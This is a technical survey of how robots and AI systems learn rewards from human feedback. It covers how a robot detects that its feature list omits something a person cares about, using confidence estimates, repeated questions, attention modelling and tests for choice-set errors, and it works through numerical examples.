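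A harder test used eight existing reward models in place of people. The researchers trained a model on the preferences of seven and adapted it to the eighth. This personal model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But all eight reward models had learned from human preferences, and they agreed so often that the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three disagreed with the majority.

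None of these tests isolates a user who cares about something no rater cared about, such as whether an answer names its sources. If φ doesn't record it, the user's comparisons will change the weights of whatever features occur with it, as happened with the laptop. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add a hand-made feature to φ, once somebody knows which one to add.

### When feedback determines the reward

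Identification has an exact condition in one idealised setting. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider a person who judges an AI system by features but may be mistaken about which features its behaviour has. Let λ(τ) be the list of true feature strengths in trajectory τ, and ε(o) the strengths that the person believes are present after an observation o. With reward weights θ, the true value of a trajectory and the person's feedback are

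G(τ) = λ(τ) · θ and F(o) = ε(o) · θ.

The learner knows the features, the beliefs and the feedback, but not θ. Suppose that the true features of every possible trajectory are some linear combination of the person's beliefs:

λ(τ) = z₁ε(o₁) + z₂ε(o₂) + …

Multiplying both sides by θ gives

G(τ) = z₁F(o₁) + z₂F(o₂) + …,

and the learner knows everything on the right. The feedback therefore fixes the value of every trajectory, including those the person never judged. If the learner has no prior knowledge about the weights, the condition is also necessary. Without it, some change to θ would leave all the feedback as it was and still alter the value of a trajectory that can occur.

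The example of the owner who always sat beside the laptop fails this condition. Each pair of paths can be described by two numbers, the difference in distance from the laptop and the difference in distance from the owner's body. The training pairs were all (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and no combination of those gives (1, −1). One accurate score for a (1, −1) pair would be enough to determine both weights.

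Lang and Forré give an example in which a child, Alice, scores four stories whose features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

| Story | Strengths of the four features | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 4 |

The four rows are independent, so only the weights −2, 2, 1 and −1 fit. Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Prior knowledge can replace data, so a learner that already knew the weights on scariness and moral lessons were opposites would not need the third story.

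In another example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The evaluator believes that none of the four has a flaw, so the scores are consistent with both a reward that favours flaws and one that punishes them. Adding a fifth piece, in which the evaluator notices a flaw, resolves the ambiguity. The evaluator still misreads the earlier piece, but this doesn't stop the learner from identifying the right reward, because the learner has access to what the evaluator believed about that piece.

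These results assume exact numerical scores and a complete account of the person's beliefs, which nobody has. Lang and Forré relax the second assumption. A learner may use a different set of features, as long as it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the person's own features allow. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity within this larger set, the learner still infers the right values. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large pre-trained models but have not tested this.

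Meeting one of the two requirements makes the other harder to meet, because a longer list of features has more combinations for the person's beliefs to cover. If the possible combinations of 4,096 features vary in 4,096 independent directions, and the learner starts with no information about the weights, it needs at least 4,096 observations.

A short list of features can meet the coverage condition and still omit something Alice cares about. If she also cared whether a story had a dog in it, the four scores would still yield exactly one set of weights for the four listed features, and the calculation would show no sign of a problem. A fifth story could expose the omission. The weights above predict −1 for a story with a moral lesson and none of the other three features. If Alice gave it 3, no weights on those four features would fit all five scores.

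## How can feedback reveal that a feature is missing?

Alice's fifth story would expose a missing feature because any mismatch with her exact scores means the feature list is wrong. The coffee robot's owner gives less precise feedback. People push the robot clumsily and sometimes pick the worse of two paths, so even a robot with all the right features will receive some feedback that its best weights don't predict. The robot has to measure how badly the feedback fits and decide when the mismatch is too large to be explained by ordinary error.

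The noisily rational choice model already contains a suitable measure, the parameter β, which describes how reliably a person picks the better option. Most systems fix β in advance, but in 2018 Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot estimate it instead. If the owner steers the cup away from their body and the robot has no feature for that, the owner's behaviour looks haphazard under every possible θ, and the estimate of β comes out low. A low estimate may mean that the owner is careless, or that they are competently pursuing something outside the hypothesis space.

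In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues call the estimated β the robot's *situational confidence*. They adapted the idea from robots that predict where pedestrians will walk and rely less on those predictions when people move unexpectedly.

### Estimating the weights and the confidence together

A Bayesian robot can keep a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of weights and confidence. After each piece of feedback, it updates them all:

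new b(θ, β) ∝ P(feedback | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

This works only if the robot fixes the length of θ. Otherwise it could raise or lower β arbitrarily and rescale θ to compensate. Bobu and colleagues therefore allow only weights whose squares add up to 1. The direction of θ then represents the trade-off between features, and β alone represents how consistently the person follows it.

The earlier owner, with weight 1 on the laptop and weight 2 on their own body, shows what the estimate can detect. A robot with both features would find θ = (0.45, 0.89) and β = √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. A robot with only the laptop feature can choose between θ = 1 and θ = −1, and its β is the size of the weight it learned before:

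| Robot's features | Pairs in which the features agree | Best θ | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and body | 10%, 50% or 90% | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 |
| Laptop only | 50% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Laptop only | 10% | −1 | 0.68 |
| Laptop only | 90% | 1 | 2.03 |

The robot raises a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. With ε = 1, it would detect a problem when the two features agreed in 50 or 10 per cent of pairs, but not at 90 per cent, because the laptop feature then predicts the owner's choices almost as well as the full feature set. More comparisons from the same room would not lower the estimate of 2.03. But if the owner moved across the table and the robot added an equal number of comparisons from there, the estimate would drop to 0.45.

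A robot that estimates β is also less confident in a wrong conclusion than one with a fixed β. After the 100 comparisons from across the table, the odds in favour of the wrong sign are 80 trillion to one with the fixed β, but about 180 to one when β is fitted separately for each sign.

No single value of the threshold ε suits every robot. If the designer measured distances in centimetres instead of metres, every β would shrink by a factor of 100. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated trajectories. Lourenço and colleagues also treat it as a number to be tuned in advance, and suggest that a robot doing safety-critical work should demand more confidence.

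How the robot should respond to a low estimate of β depends on its job. If it is carrying something with a person, it can stop and ask what the person meant. If it is only working near someone, it can discard the push and keep working. In either case, it can instead plan for the average of its belief over θ, which needs no threshold for what counts as low. When β = 0, the feedback is equally probable under every θ, so the robot's belief doesn't change and it in effect ignores the feedback.

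### Twelve people demonstrate four preferences

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee over a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot always had the three features from the running example, but the researchers varied what they asked people to demonstrate.

The choice model requires a sum over every path the arm could take, which is impossible to compute. The researchers approximated it with a sum over 1,500 sample paths, each the best path for a random set of weights. They acknowledge having no theoretical justification for choosing the sample paths this way. They considered 19 directions for θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, so the robot's belief was a table of 171 probabilities.

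| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 people | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Avoiding their own body | No | Low confidence, with all weights about equally likely | Lower still |
| Avoiding their own body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some people, low confidence for others | Low confidence, with avoiding the laptop slightly ahead |
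| Keeping the cup near the table | Yes | Several weights favoured, with no clear winner | Right weights, fairly high confidence |

When people demonstrated how to avoid the laptop, two of them came too close to it. In the example the researchers highlight, the most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration. The two poor demonstrations lowered it to about 1 for the whole group, though the robot still found the right weights.

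The new starting position produced the method's most serious failure. Some people's paths around their own body also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop, just as the laptop-only robot did when its two features agreed in 90 per cent of pairs. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for their demonstrations. If a robot received only the first kind of demonstration, nothing would indicate that a feature was missing. Combining all 12 helped because people happened to solve the same problem in different ways.

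The table preference shows the opposite error. The robot's feature adds up the cup's distance to the table over the whole path, so the path that minimizes this total lowers the cup immediately and moves it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations therefore appeared flawed even though the robot had the right feature, and only the combined evidence of all 12 showed that the feature wasn't missing. A missing feature is only one of several possible causes of a low β.

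### How wasteful was the push?

A robot can process demonstrations slowly, but it has to respond to a push while its arm is still moving. Updating a whole table of weights and confidences takes too long, so the 2018 paper introduced a shortcut that assumes people first decide what feature values the path should have and then give the smallest push that produces them.

Let u be the person's push, a list of the k torques it applies to the arm's joints, and let ‖u‖² be its squared effort, the sum of the squared torques. The robot calculates how the push would bend its planned path, then calculates the new path's known features. It then searches for u*, the lowest-effort push that would have had the same effect on those features. If u took much more effort than u*, the person was probably trying to achieve something else.

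After approximating the sum over all other possible pushes with a bell curve, Bobu and colleagues obtain

P(u | β) ∝ β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where λ sets how much people dislike effort. The logarithm of this is (k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), plus a constant. It is greatest where its slope with respect to β is zero, which gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Suppose the arm has seven joints, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. Suppose also, for simplicity, that squared effort is the sum of a downward part and a sideways part. An owner who wants the cup lower pushes mostly down, with 9 units of squared effort downward and 1 sideways. Pushing straight down would have changed the height by the same amount with only 9 units, so β̂ = 7 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 3.5. An owner who wants the cup away from their body pushes mostly sideways, with 2 units downward and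 8 sideways. The same change in height required only 2 units, so β̂ = 7 / (2 × (10 − 2)) ≈ 0.44.

The formula depends on the strength of a push as well as its direction. If the second owner pushed in the same direction with about a third of the force, the squared efforts would be 1 and 0.2, and β̂ would rise to 4.4. The robot would then treat a gentle sideways push as more reliable than a firm downward one. The harm is limited because a gentle push also changes the known features less, so it affects the weights less.

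### Scaling the change in the weights

To limit unintended learning, Bobu and colleagues multiply the standard change in the weights by a factor g between 0 and 1:

new θ = θ + α × g × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of each step. When g = 1 this is the standard rule, and when g = 0 the push changes nothing.

To find g, the robot considers whether any weights on its known features explain the push. It first uses β̂ to estimate the probability that some do and the probability that none do. This step relies on data about how β̂ is distributed in each case, which the researchers collected by telling people what to correct. The robot then calculates how well each possibility predicts the new feature values. Those values should earn a high reward under θ if the push is explained; otherwise, the method treats them as random variation around the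 old ones.

For example, suppose a β̂ of 0.44 is nine times as common for unexplained pushes as for explained ones, and the two kinds are equally common overall. A push with that β̂ then has a 10 per cent chance of being explained. If both possibilities predict the new feature values equally well, g is 0.1, and a push that would have changed the height weight by 0.5 changes it by 0.05.

The value of λ does not matter as long as the designer uses the same one for calibration and learning. The assumed spread of the random variation matters more. If the spread is extremely narrow or extremely wide, g goes to 1 and the robot learns from everything. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to set the spread, and chose a value by checking that the weights changed when and only when they should.

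### Testing the method on real pushes

The researchers recruited 12 more people to provide the calibration data. They told each person to use one push during the movement to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person's body. The robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. The researchers then recalculated β̂ for different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained with one set and unexplained with another.

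Pushes that the robot's known features could explain gave significantly higher confidence than pushes they couldn't explain (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Confidence was close to zero for unexplained pushes but varied widely for explained ones, because some people pushed much more accurately than others. The test compares averages, so it doesn't measure how often a robot would misjudge individual pushes. An inaccurate push about a known feature could still give confidence as low as an unexplained push.

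A further study tested the method on a robot that learned as it moved. Another 12 people, ten with technical backgrounds, corrected the robot when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot sometimes had the relevant feature and sometimes lacked it. Before they started, participants watched the path the robot should learn, so that everyone taught the same preference. They used both the standard rule and the new one, without knowing how either worked.

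The researchers measured *regret*, the difference in features between the ideal path and the path the robot took. They also measured how far the weights travelled during learning, since weights that swing back and forth travel farther.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

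In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task (p = 0.348) or for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). We would expect this if the method works as intended, because someone who straightens the cup no longer has to undo a change in its height, but the robot still cannot learn to keep the cup straight.

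Some later methods reduce unintended learning in other ways. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) changes only the weight of the feature that a push affects most, on the grounds that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) has people move the objects rather than the robot's path. If the owner slides the laptop away from the path, only the laptop has changed, so it must be what the owner cares about. This removes the ambiguity for preferences about objects, but moving an object is not an obvious way to show that a cup should stay upright.

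Ignoring a push protects the weights, but the robot doesn't learn what the person was trying to teach. A later method by Bobu and colleagues uses the same estimate to decide how the robot should respond. If the estimate is above the threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. If it is below, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

### Would the robot have followed each order?

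A robot that cannot learn the missing feature can at least follow a person's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences, θ, from their orders and may disobey them. A robot that always obeys carries out every mistaken order. One with the right features can do better, because it learns what the person generally wants and so recognises an occasional bad order.

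In simulations, missing features removed this advantage. The robot disobeyed more than it should have and could perform worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still outperformed the one that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features, which conflicts with the case for short feature lists.

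One test for missing features relies on how a maximum likelihood robot responds to its first order. Because it has no other evidence, the robot picks feature weights that make the order look good. It therefore obeys if some weights make the order the best option, provided the weights are allowed to be large enough. If no such weights exist, the robot refuses, no matter how much it learns later.

Suppose the coffee robot has only the laptop feature and can choose among ten paths. The best path is the one farthest from the laptop if the weight is positive and the one nearest to it if the weight is negative. No weight makes any of the other eight the best. If the owner chooses paths by their distance from the owner's own body, and this is unrelated to the distance from the laptop, the path they choose will be the nearest to or farthest from the laptop only about one time in five.

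A robot with the right features should nearly always obey an order if it is the only one the robot has ever received. The robot can use this to check its features before it starts acting independently. It obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had received no others. If it would have obeyed too few of them, it continues to obey all orders. In simulations with ten options at each step, robots with this check did better than unchecked ones when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

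The check becomes less able to detect a missing feature as the feature set grows. With one feature, only two of ten paths can be best. With nine or more, each path in almost any set of ten is best under some weights, so the robot would pass the check whatever its owner ordered. Situational confidence also becomes less reliable as features are added.

A robot can also pass a test because it cannot tell a good action from a bad one, as the robot in Carey's example did in its trial period.

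### Giving back the controls

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers an assistive arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot guesses the person's goal and contributes some of the motion. The robot's hypothesis space is often a short list of goals, such as the cups on a table. If the person wants to open the fridge and the fridge isn't on the list, the robot may pull the arm towards a cup.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, estimate a separate β for each known goal. The robot adds the cost of the person's path so far to the cost of the best way to finish from there. It then subtracts the cost of the best complete path. The result is the extra cost the person has incurred if that really is their goal. After t time steps, with k numbers in each action,

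β̂ = tk / (2 × extra cost).

The formula for β̂ includes the number of steps because small errors accumulate, so a long path would otherwise look worse than a short one. In practice, the researchers add a constant to the extra cost to keep the confidence from becoming infinite. Without that constant, after ten steps with a seven-jointed arm, an extra cost of 10 gives a β̂ of 3.5, and 80 gives 0.44.

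The robot finds the most likely goal and gives the person a share of the control equal to 1/β̂, up to 1. When β̂ is 3.5, the person supplies 29 per cent of the motion and the robot supplies the rest, and when β̂ is 0.44, the person has full control. If β̂ is below the threshold for every known goal, the robot treats the task as a new one.

Zurek and colleagues moved the robot's arm efficiently towards a goal that the robot didn't know. The robot's confidence stayed low for both goals it did know, so the person would have kept control. However, one of the known goals fitted the movement slightly less badly than the other, and its probability quickly rose to nearly 1. A robot that based its share of control on the probability of its most likely goal would therefore have taken full control and gone to the wrong place.

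The researchers also had 11 people steer a simulated arm from a keyboard. Participants moved it to a goal the robot knew, moved it to a goal the robot did not know, and poured from a cup, which was also new to the robot. On the known goal, the confidence method was no worse than standard assistance. On the new tasks, it required less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005) than standard assistance, and its results were close to those of people steering unaided.

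Standard assistance looked better at pouring on one measure, the sum of squared speeds. The researchers attribute this to the robot forcing people smoothly towards the wrong goal and preventing them from pouring at all. The path scored well because it was efficient, even though the task had failed.

Participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the robot learned a cost function for each. Pouring was then easier than without the robot's help. Reaching the new goal took less effort but was no more accurate, perhaps because the task was already easy. On both new tasks, people rated the robot's understanding and usefulness poorly until it had learned from their demonstrations. Like the participants who pushed the coffee robot, they gave it little credit for just staying out of the way.

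Zurek and colleagues warn that a robot could wrongly classify a very erratic operator pursuing a known goal as starting something new. It would then withdraw its help from someone who particularly needed it.

### Detectors without a confidence estimate

A robot can also check whether a task is familiar instead of calculating how well a known goal explains it. The robot in *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) starts without a list of goals. It records how a person performs everyday tasks, such as opening a fridge, and learns to imitate those movements. A separate network, called a discriminator, checks whether the current movement resembles anything recorded. The robot helps if the movement is familiar and otherwise returns control to the person.

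In Jonnavittula and colleagues' user studies, including a pilot with a disabled person who regularly uses a robot arm, their method matched existing approaches on known tasks and outperformed them on new ones. But if an owner has always steered the arm around their own body, the robot could learn to recognise and repeat that movement without representing the reason for it. It might then help well enough in the usual kitchen, but it would have no feature to adjust if the owner sat somewhere else.

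Several newer detectors look for more specific faults. Lourenço and colleagues add a second confidence estimate to test whether a known feature would explain the push if that feature had moved with an object in the room. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which can reveal that a known feature is underspecified but not that one is missing.

The most recent method, in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses spoken corrections. The robot passes the correction and its current feature list to a language model, which returns 1 if the existing features cover what the person said. Otherwise, it returns 0 and proposes a new feature. A single remark such as "keep that away from me" can therefore reveal a missing feature even when the accompanying push also moves the cup away from the laptop. Situational confidence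 would miss the problem because the laptop feature explains the push.

This method depends on the person stating the preference and on the language model judging it correctly. The designers assume that a correction shows which features matter, not how much they matter, but everyday remarks often mix the two. If the owner says "farther from the laptop", a robot that already has a laptop feature only needs to give it a larger weight. If the language model wrongly returned a 0, the robot would add a second laptop feature. If the model wrongly returned a 1 for "keep that away from me", the robot would keep adjusting its existing weights instead of adding the missing feature.

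## How can a missing feature be told apart from other causes of inconsistent feedback?

A low estimate of β can have several causes besides a missing feature. For example, the owner may have been careless or distracted, or the robot may be wrong about which paths the owner could have shown it. These explanations lead to different predictions, so the robot can often tell them apart by asking another question or analysing the same feedback differently.

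### Asking the same question twice

A random error changes from one occasion to the next, while a preference that the robot cannot represent influences the owner every time. Take the owner who gives weight 1 to distance from the laptop and weight 2 to distance from their own body, and suppose the two features agree in half the pairs. A robot with only the laptop feature expects the owner to pick the path farther from the laptop with probability 0.611 in every pair. If it shows each pair twice, it expects two matching answers with probability

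0.611² + 0.389² = 0.37 + 0.15 = 0.52.

The owner actually picks that path with probability 0.953 when the features agree and 0.269 when they disagree. The true probability of matching answers is therefore

0.5 × (0.953² + 0.047²) + 0.5 × (0.269² + 0.731²) = 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.76.

An owner who cared only about the laptop, with a weight of 0.45, would pick the farther path just as often overall but would give the same answer to a repeated question only 52 per cent of the time. The gap between 52 and 76 per cent is twice the variance of the owner's choice probability across pairs that look alike to the robot. A variance can't be negative, so a missing feature can only raise self-agreement above the prediction.

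The test also works when the features agree in 90 per cent of pairs, where the estimate of β did not reveal a problem. The robot then predicts that the owner's answers will agree in 80 per cent of repeated pairs, and they agree in 88 per cent. But the robot would need about 90 repeated pairs for that gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 20 in the first case.

This arithmetic assumes that the owner makes independent errors and doesn't remember their first answers. Suppose an owner who cares only about the laptop remembers half of their answers and repeats them. Their self-agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, the same value that the missing feature produced.

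Researchers who repeat questions try to disguise the repeats. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session appeared twice in that session and again in later ones, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. People departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Someone who gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time will answer a repeated question the same way both times in 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²).

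Self-agreement also depends on how hard the question is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time when almost everybody favoured the same patient, compared with 12 to 14 per cent when opinion was divided. The noisily rational choice model predicts more errors when two options are close in value, so a robot should compare self-agreement with its model's prediction for those particular questions rather than with a fixed standard.

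People may also change their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer features. A change like this lowers self-agreement between sessions and can hide a missing feature, but it should have much less effect on answers to questions repeated within one session.

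Vision researchers call this technique the double-pass method. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that if the two images are identical, any difference between the answers must come from the observer. Self-agreement also limits how well any model could predict the observer. According to *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, if a person repeats their own answer on a share x of two-way choices, the share of their answers that the best possible model matches is between x and (1 + √(2x − 1))/2.

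For the owner with 76 per cent self-agreement, the limits are 76 and 86 per cent. A robot with both features would predict 84 per cent of choices correctly. The laptop-only robot would predict only 61 per cent, so it must be missing something systematic. But when the features agree in 90 per cent of pairs, the laptop-only robot predicts 88 per cent of choices, which is just inside the limits for that case, so a designer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

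*Modeling second-order boundary perception* applied this kind of check to five observers. Two of its three models came within about two percentage points of the observers' agreement with themselves. The third fell short by up to five points, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few observers.

### Was the person paying attention?

A single β cannot describe an owner who is careful about the cup's angle and careless about the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β:

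P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …).

A β of zero for the laptop means the owner wasn't attending to it, and a θ of zero means they don't care about it. The product of β and θ is zero in both cases, so the demonstrations look the same and the robot has to ask the owner which explanation is correct.

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), chooses what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, because people who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate a group of demonstrators for each possible subset of features that people might attend to. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each group and record each feature's variance. This gives every feature two reference distributions, one for when people attend to it and one for when they don't.

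The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as common among demonstrators who neglect the laptop as among those who attend to it. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 8/9. Irrelevant features vary widely too, so before this step a language model removes those that most people wouldn't consider important for the task.

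Next, the robot names the doubtful feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it fits the weights, it gives that feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones.

In simulation, a coffee robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then up to five more. ASQ recovered the true reward better than random questions did, whichever feature was neglected, and also when four irrelevant objects were added. When two features were neglected, the size of ASQ's advantage depended on which two. Neglecting height did little harm even before the robot asked any questions, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

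The researchers then had 12 people teach a real robot arm. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the robot's preferred paths, as a share of the range from worst to best.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| Named the doubtful feature | +0.021 |

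Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but only that condition used the separate values of β. When all three conditions used them, the differences were no longer significant. Without them, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017. The benefit therefore came more from telling the robot what people were attending to than from better demonstrations.

Naming a feature does not tell people which behavior to demonstrate. When the robot asked participants to focus on distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. By design, the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether ASQ can detect neglect in real people's demonstrations.

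In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the comparison whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and can ask the person to focus on the neglected features.

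Across 20 simulated cases, this starting belief improved the reward by an average of 13.0 per cent over standard comparison learning after five questions, and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one case. In a study with 12 people, the starting belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and they worked better together. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had given demonstrations. But in the simulations, explanations became a disadvantage after many questions when only one feature was neglected. People who focus on a single feature provide no information about how to trade it off against the others.

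Neither method can find a feature outside the robot's candidate set. If the owner sat in several different chairs and guided the cup around their body each time, a robot with no feature for distance to the owner would record only that the distance to the laptop varied, and it would ask about the laptop.

### A feature that fails in new surroundings

A robot may also have learned the right feature in a room that has since changed. Lourenço and colleagues test for this when a push leads to a low β. The robot works out how far each object has moved since training. If the laptop has moved 40 centimetres to the right, the robot shifts both its planned path and the pushed path 40 centimetres to the left, as though the laptop were still in its old place. It then re-estimates β separately for each known feature.

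In the example, the laptop has moved and a vase has stayed where it was. The robot's two learned features are both zero near the laptop's new position, so neither can explain a push there. After the shift, the laptop feature falls from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the pushed one, while the vase feature stays at zero. The smallest push that would produce the same change in the laptop feature is the one the person gave, so the new β is very large. For the vase feature, the smallest push is zero, so with seven joints, λ = 1 and a squared effort of 10, its β would be 7 / (2 × 10) = 0.35.

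A high value for one feature means the robot should move that feature along with the object. If every value is low, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

The evidence is limited to this one simulated scene with two objects. The method assumes that each push concerns a single feature. It could mistake a missing feature for an existing one that has moved. If the owner carries the laptop to another chair and then pushes the cup away from their own body, the shifted laptop feature will explain the push well.

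### Options that the person never had

People can only choose among the options they have noticed and can carry out. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches their eye, and who never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

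The researchers simulated this error in four grid worlds with lava, giving the person and the robot different ideas of which demonstrations were possible. They measured how much worse the robot performed than one with the correct set of demonstrations. The median loss was zero in every class of error. When the person could give the best demonstration, the average loss was 0.04 if the robot assumed too few demonstrations were possible and −0.04 if it assumed too many, so overestimating helped slightly.

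The average loss was 2.06. The largest was 24.7, which occurred when the robot both wrongly assumed that the person could have given the best demonstration and overlooked other options that they did have. In one such case, both of the person's possible routes were long and crossed lava, and they picked the slightly better one. The robot assumed that shorter, safer routes were available, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options.

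A robot may be wrong about which options a person had. The error is obvious if the person does something the robot had ruled out. Otherwise it can look like a preference, and repeating the question doesn't help, because a shopper may buy the same expensive, brightly packaged peanuts every week. The robot can instead put that packet and a cheaper one in front of the shopper. If they now choose the cheaper one, the robot was wrong about their options. If they still choose the expensive one, they may like the packaging or know something about the peanuts that the robot does not record.

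### A wrong model of how people choose

The noisily rational choice model may itself be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much harm this can do when a learner observes a person's behaviour over many steps. They score the difference between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank every way of behaving in the same order.

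Assuming the wrong β does no harm by this measure. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount future rewards, or about how actions change the world, the difference can reach 0.5, which means the rewards are nearly unrelated. For example, gaining 1,000 now and losing 1,111 at the next step is worth almost nothing to someone who multiplies the next step's reward by 0.9, so it barely affects their behaviour. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.91 values the same sequence at about −11, and larger gains and losses produce larger errors.

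These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the learner to fewer functions may prevent some of these cases. But the true reward must then be among the remaining functions, and a missing feature would exclude it.

A designer can keep the features fixed, try another choice model and check whether the poor fit disappears. This test may be inconclusive because a flexible enough choice model could fit almost any feedback. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner cannot recover both a person's reward and their way of choosing from one set of data just by preferring the simplest joint explanation. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a low β comes from the features or the choice model.

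Mirror-image paths avoid much of this difficulty. If two paths match in every known feature at every moment, any choice model that depends only on those features predicts that the owner is equally likely to pick either one, provided the robot shuffles which it shows first. Suppose the robot shows ten such pairs twice, and the owner picks the same path both times in every pair. If only the known features mattered and the answers were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The robot doesn't have to know what the missing feature is, but the paths must differ in it. For example, if the missing feature is distance from the owner, the test can't detect it when the owner sits exactly between the two paths.

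### Several people in one data set

Feedback can look random when it combines people who are each fairly consistent. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' questions, 53 per cent of the answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other. Two answers from different people would therefore match about half the time, as they would if everyone answered at random. But participants gave their own usual answer 86 per cent of the time, so two answers from the same person would match about 76 per cent of the time.

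Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects feedback but is not an input to the reward model, including who gave an answer, what instructions they had and random errors. They prove that a standard learner that pools the answers ranks options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

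The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the learner can give each option any score. Let p(a, b) be the share of answers that prefer a to b. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, the best-fitting scores R satisfy, for every option a,

sum over b of σ(R(a) − R(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b).

The right-hand side is proportional to the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with R(a), so an option with a higher Borda count must receive a higher score.

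For example, a household of five is choosing a route for the coffee robot. Three people rank the window route first, the bookcase route second and the door route last. The other two rank the bookcase first, the door second and the window last. The window beats each other route by three votes to two, so its average share is 60 per cent. The bookcase gets 40 per cent against the window and 100 per cent against the door, an average of 70 per cent. The learner therefore ranks the bookcase first, even though most of the household prefers the window.

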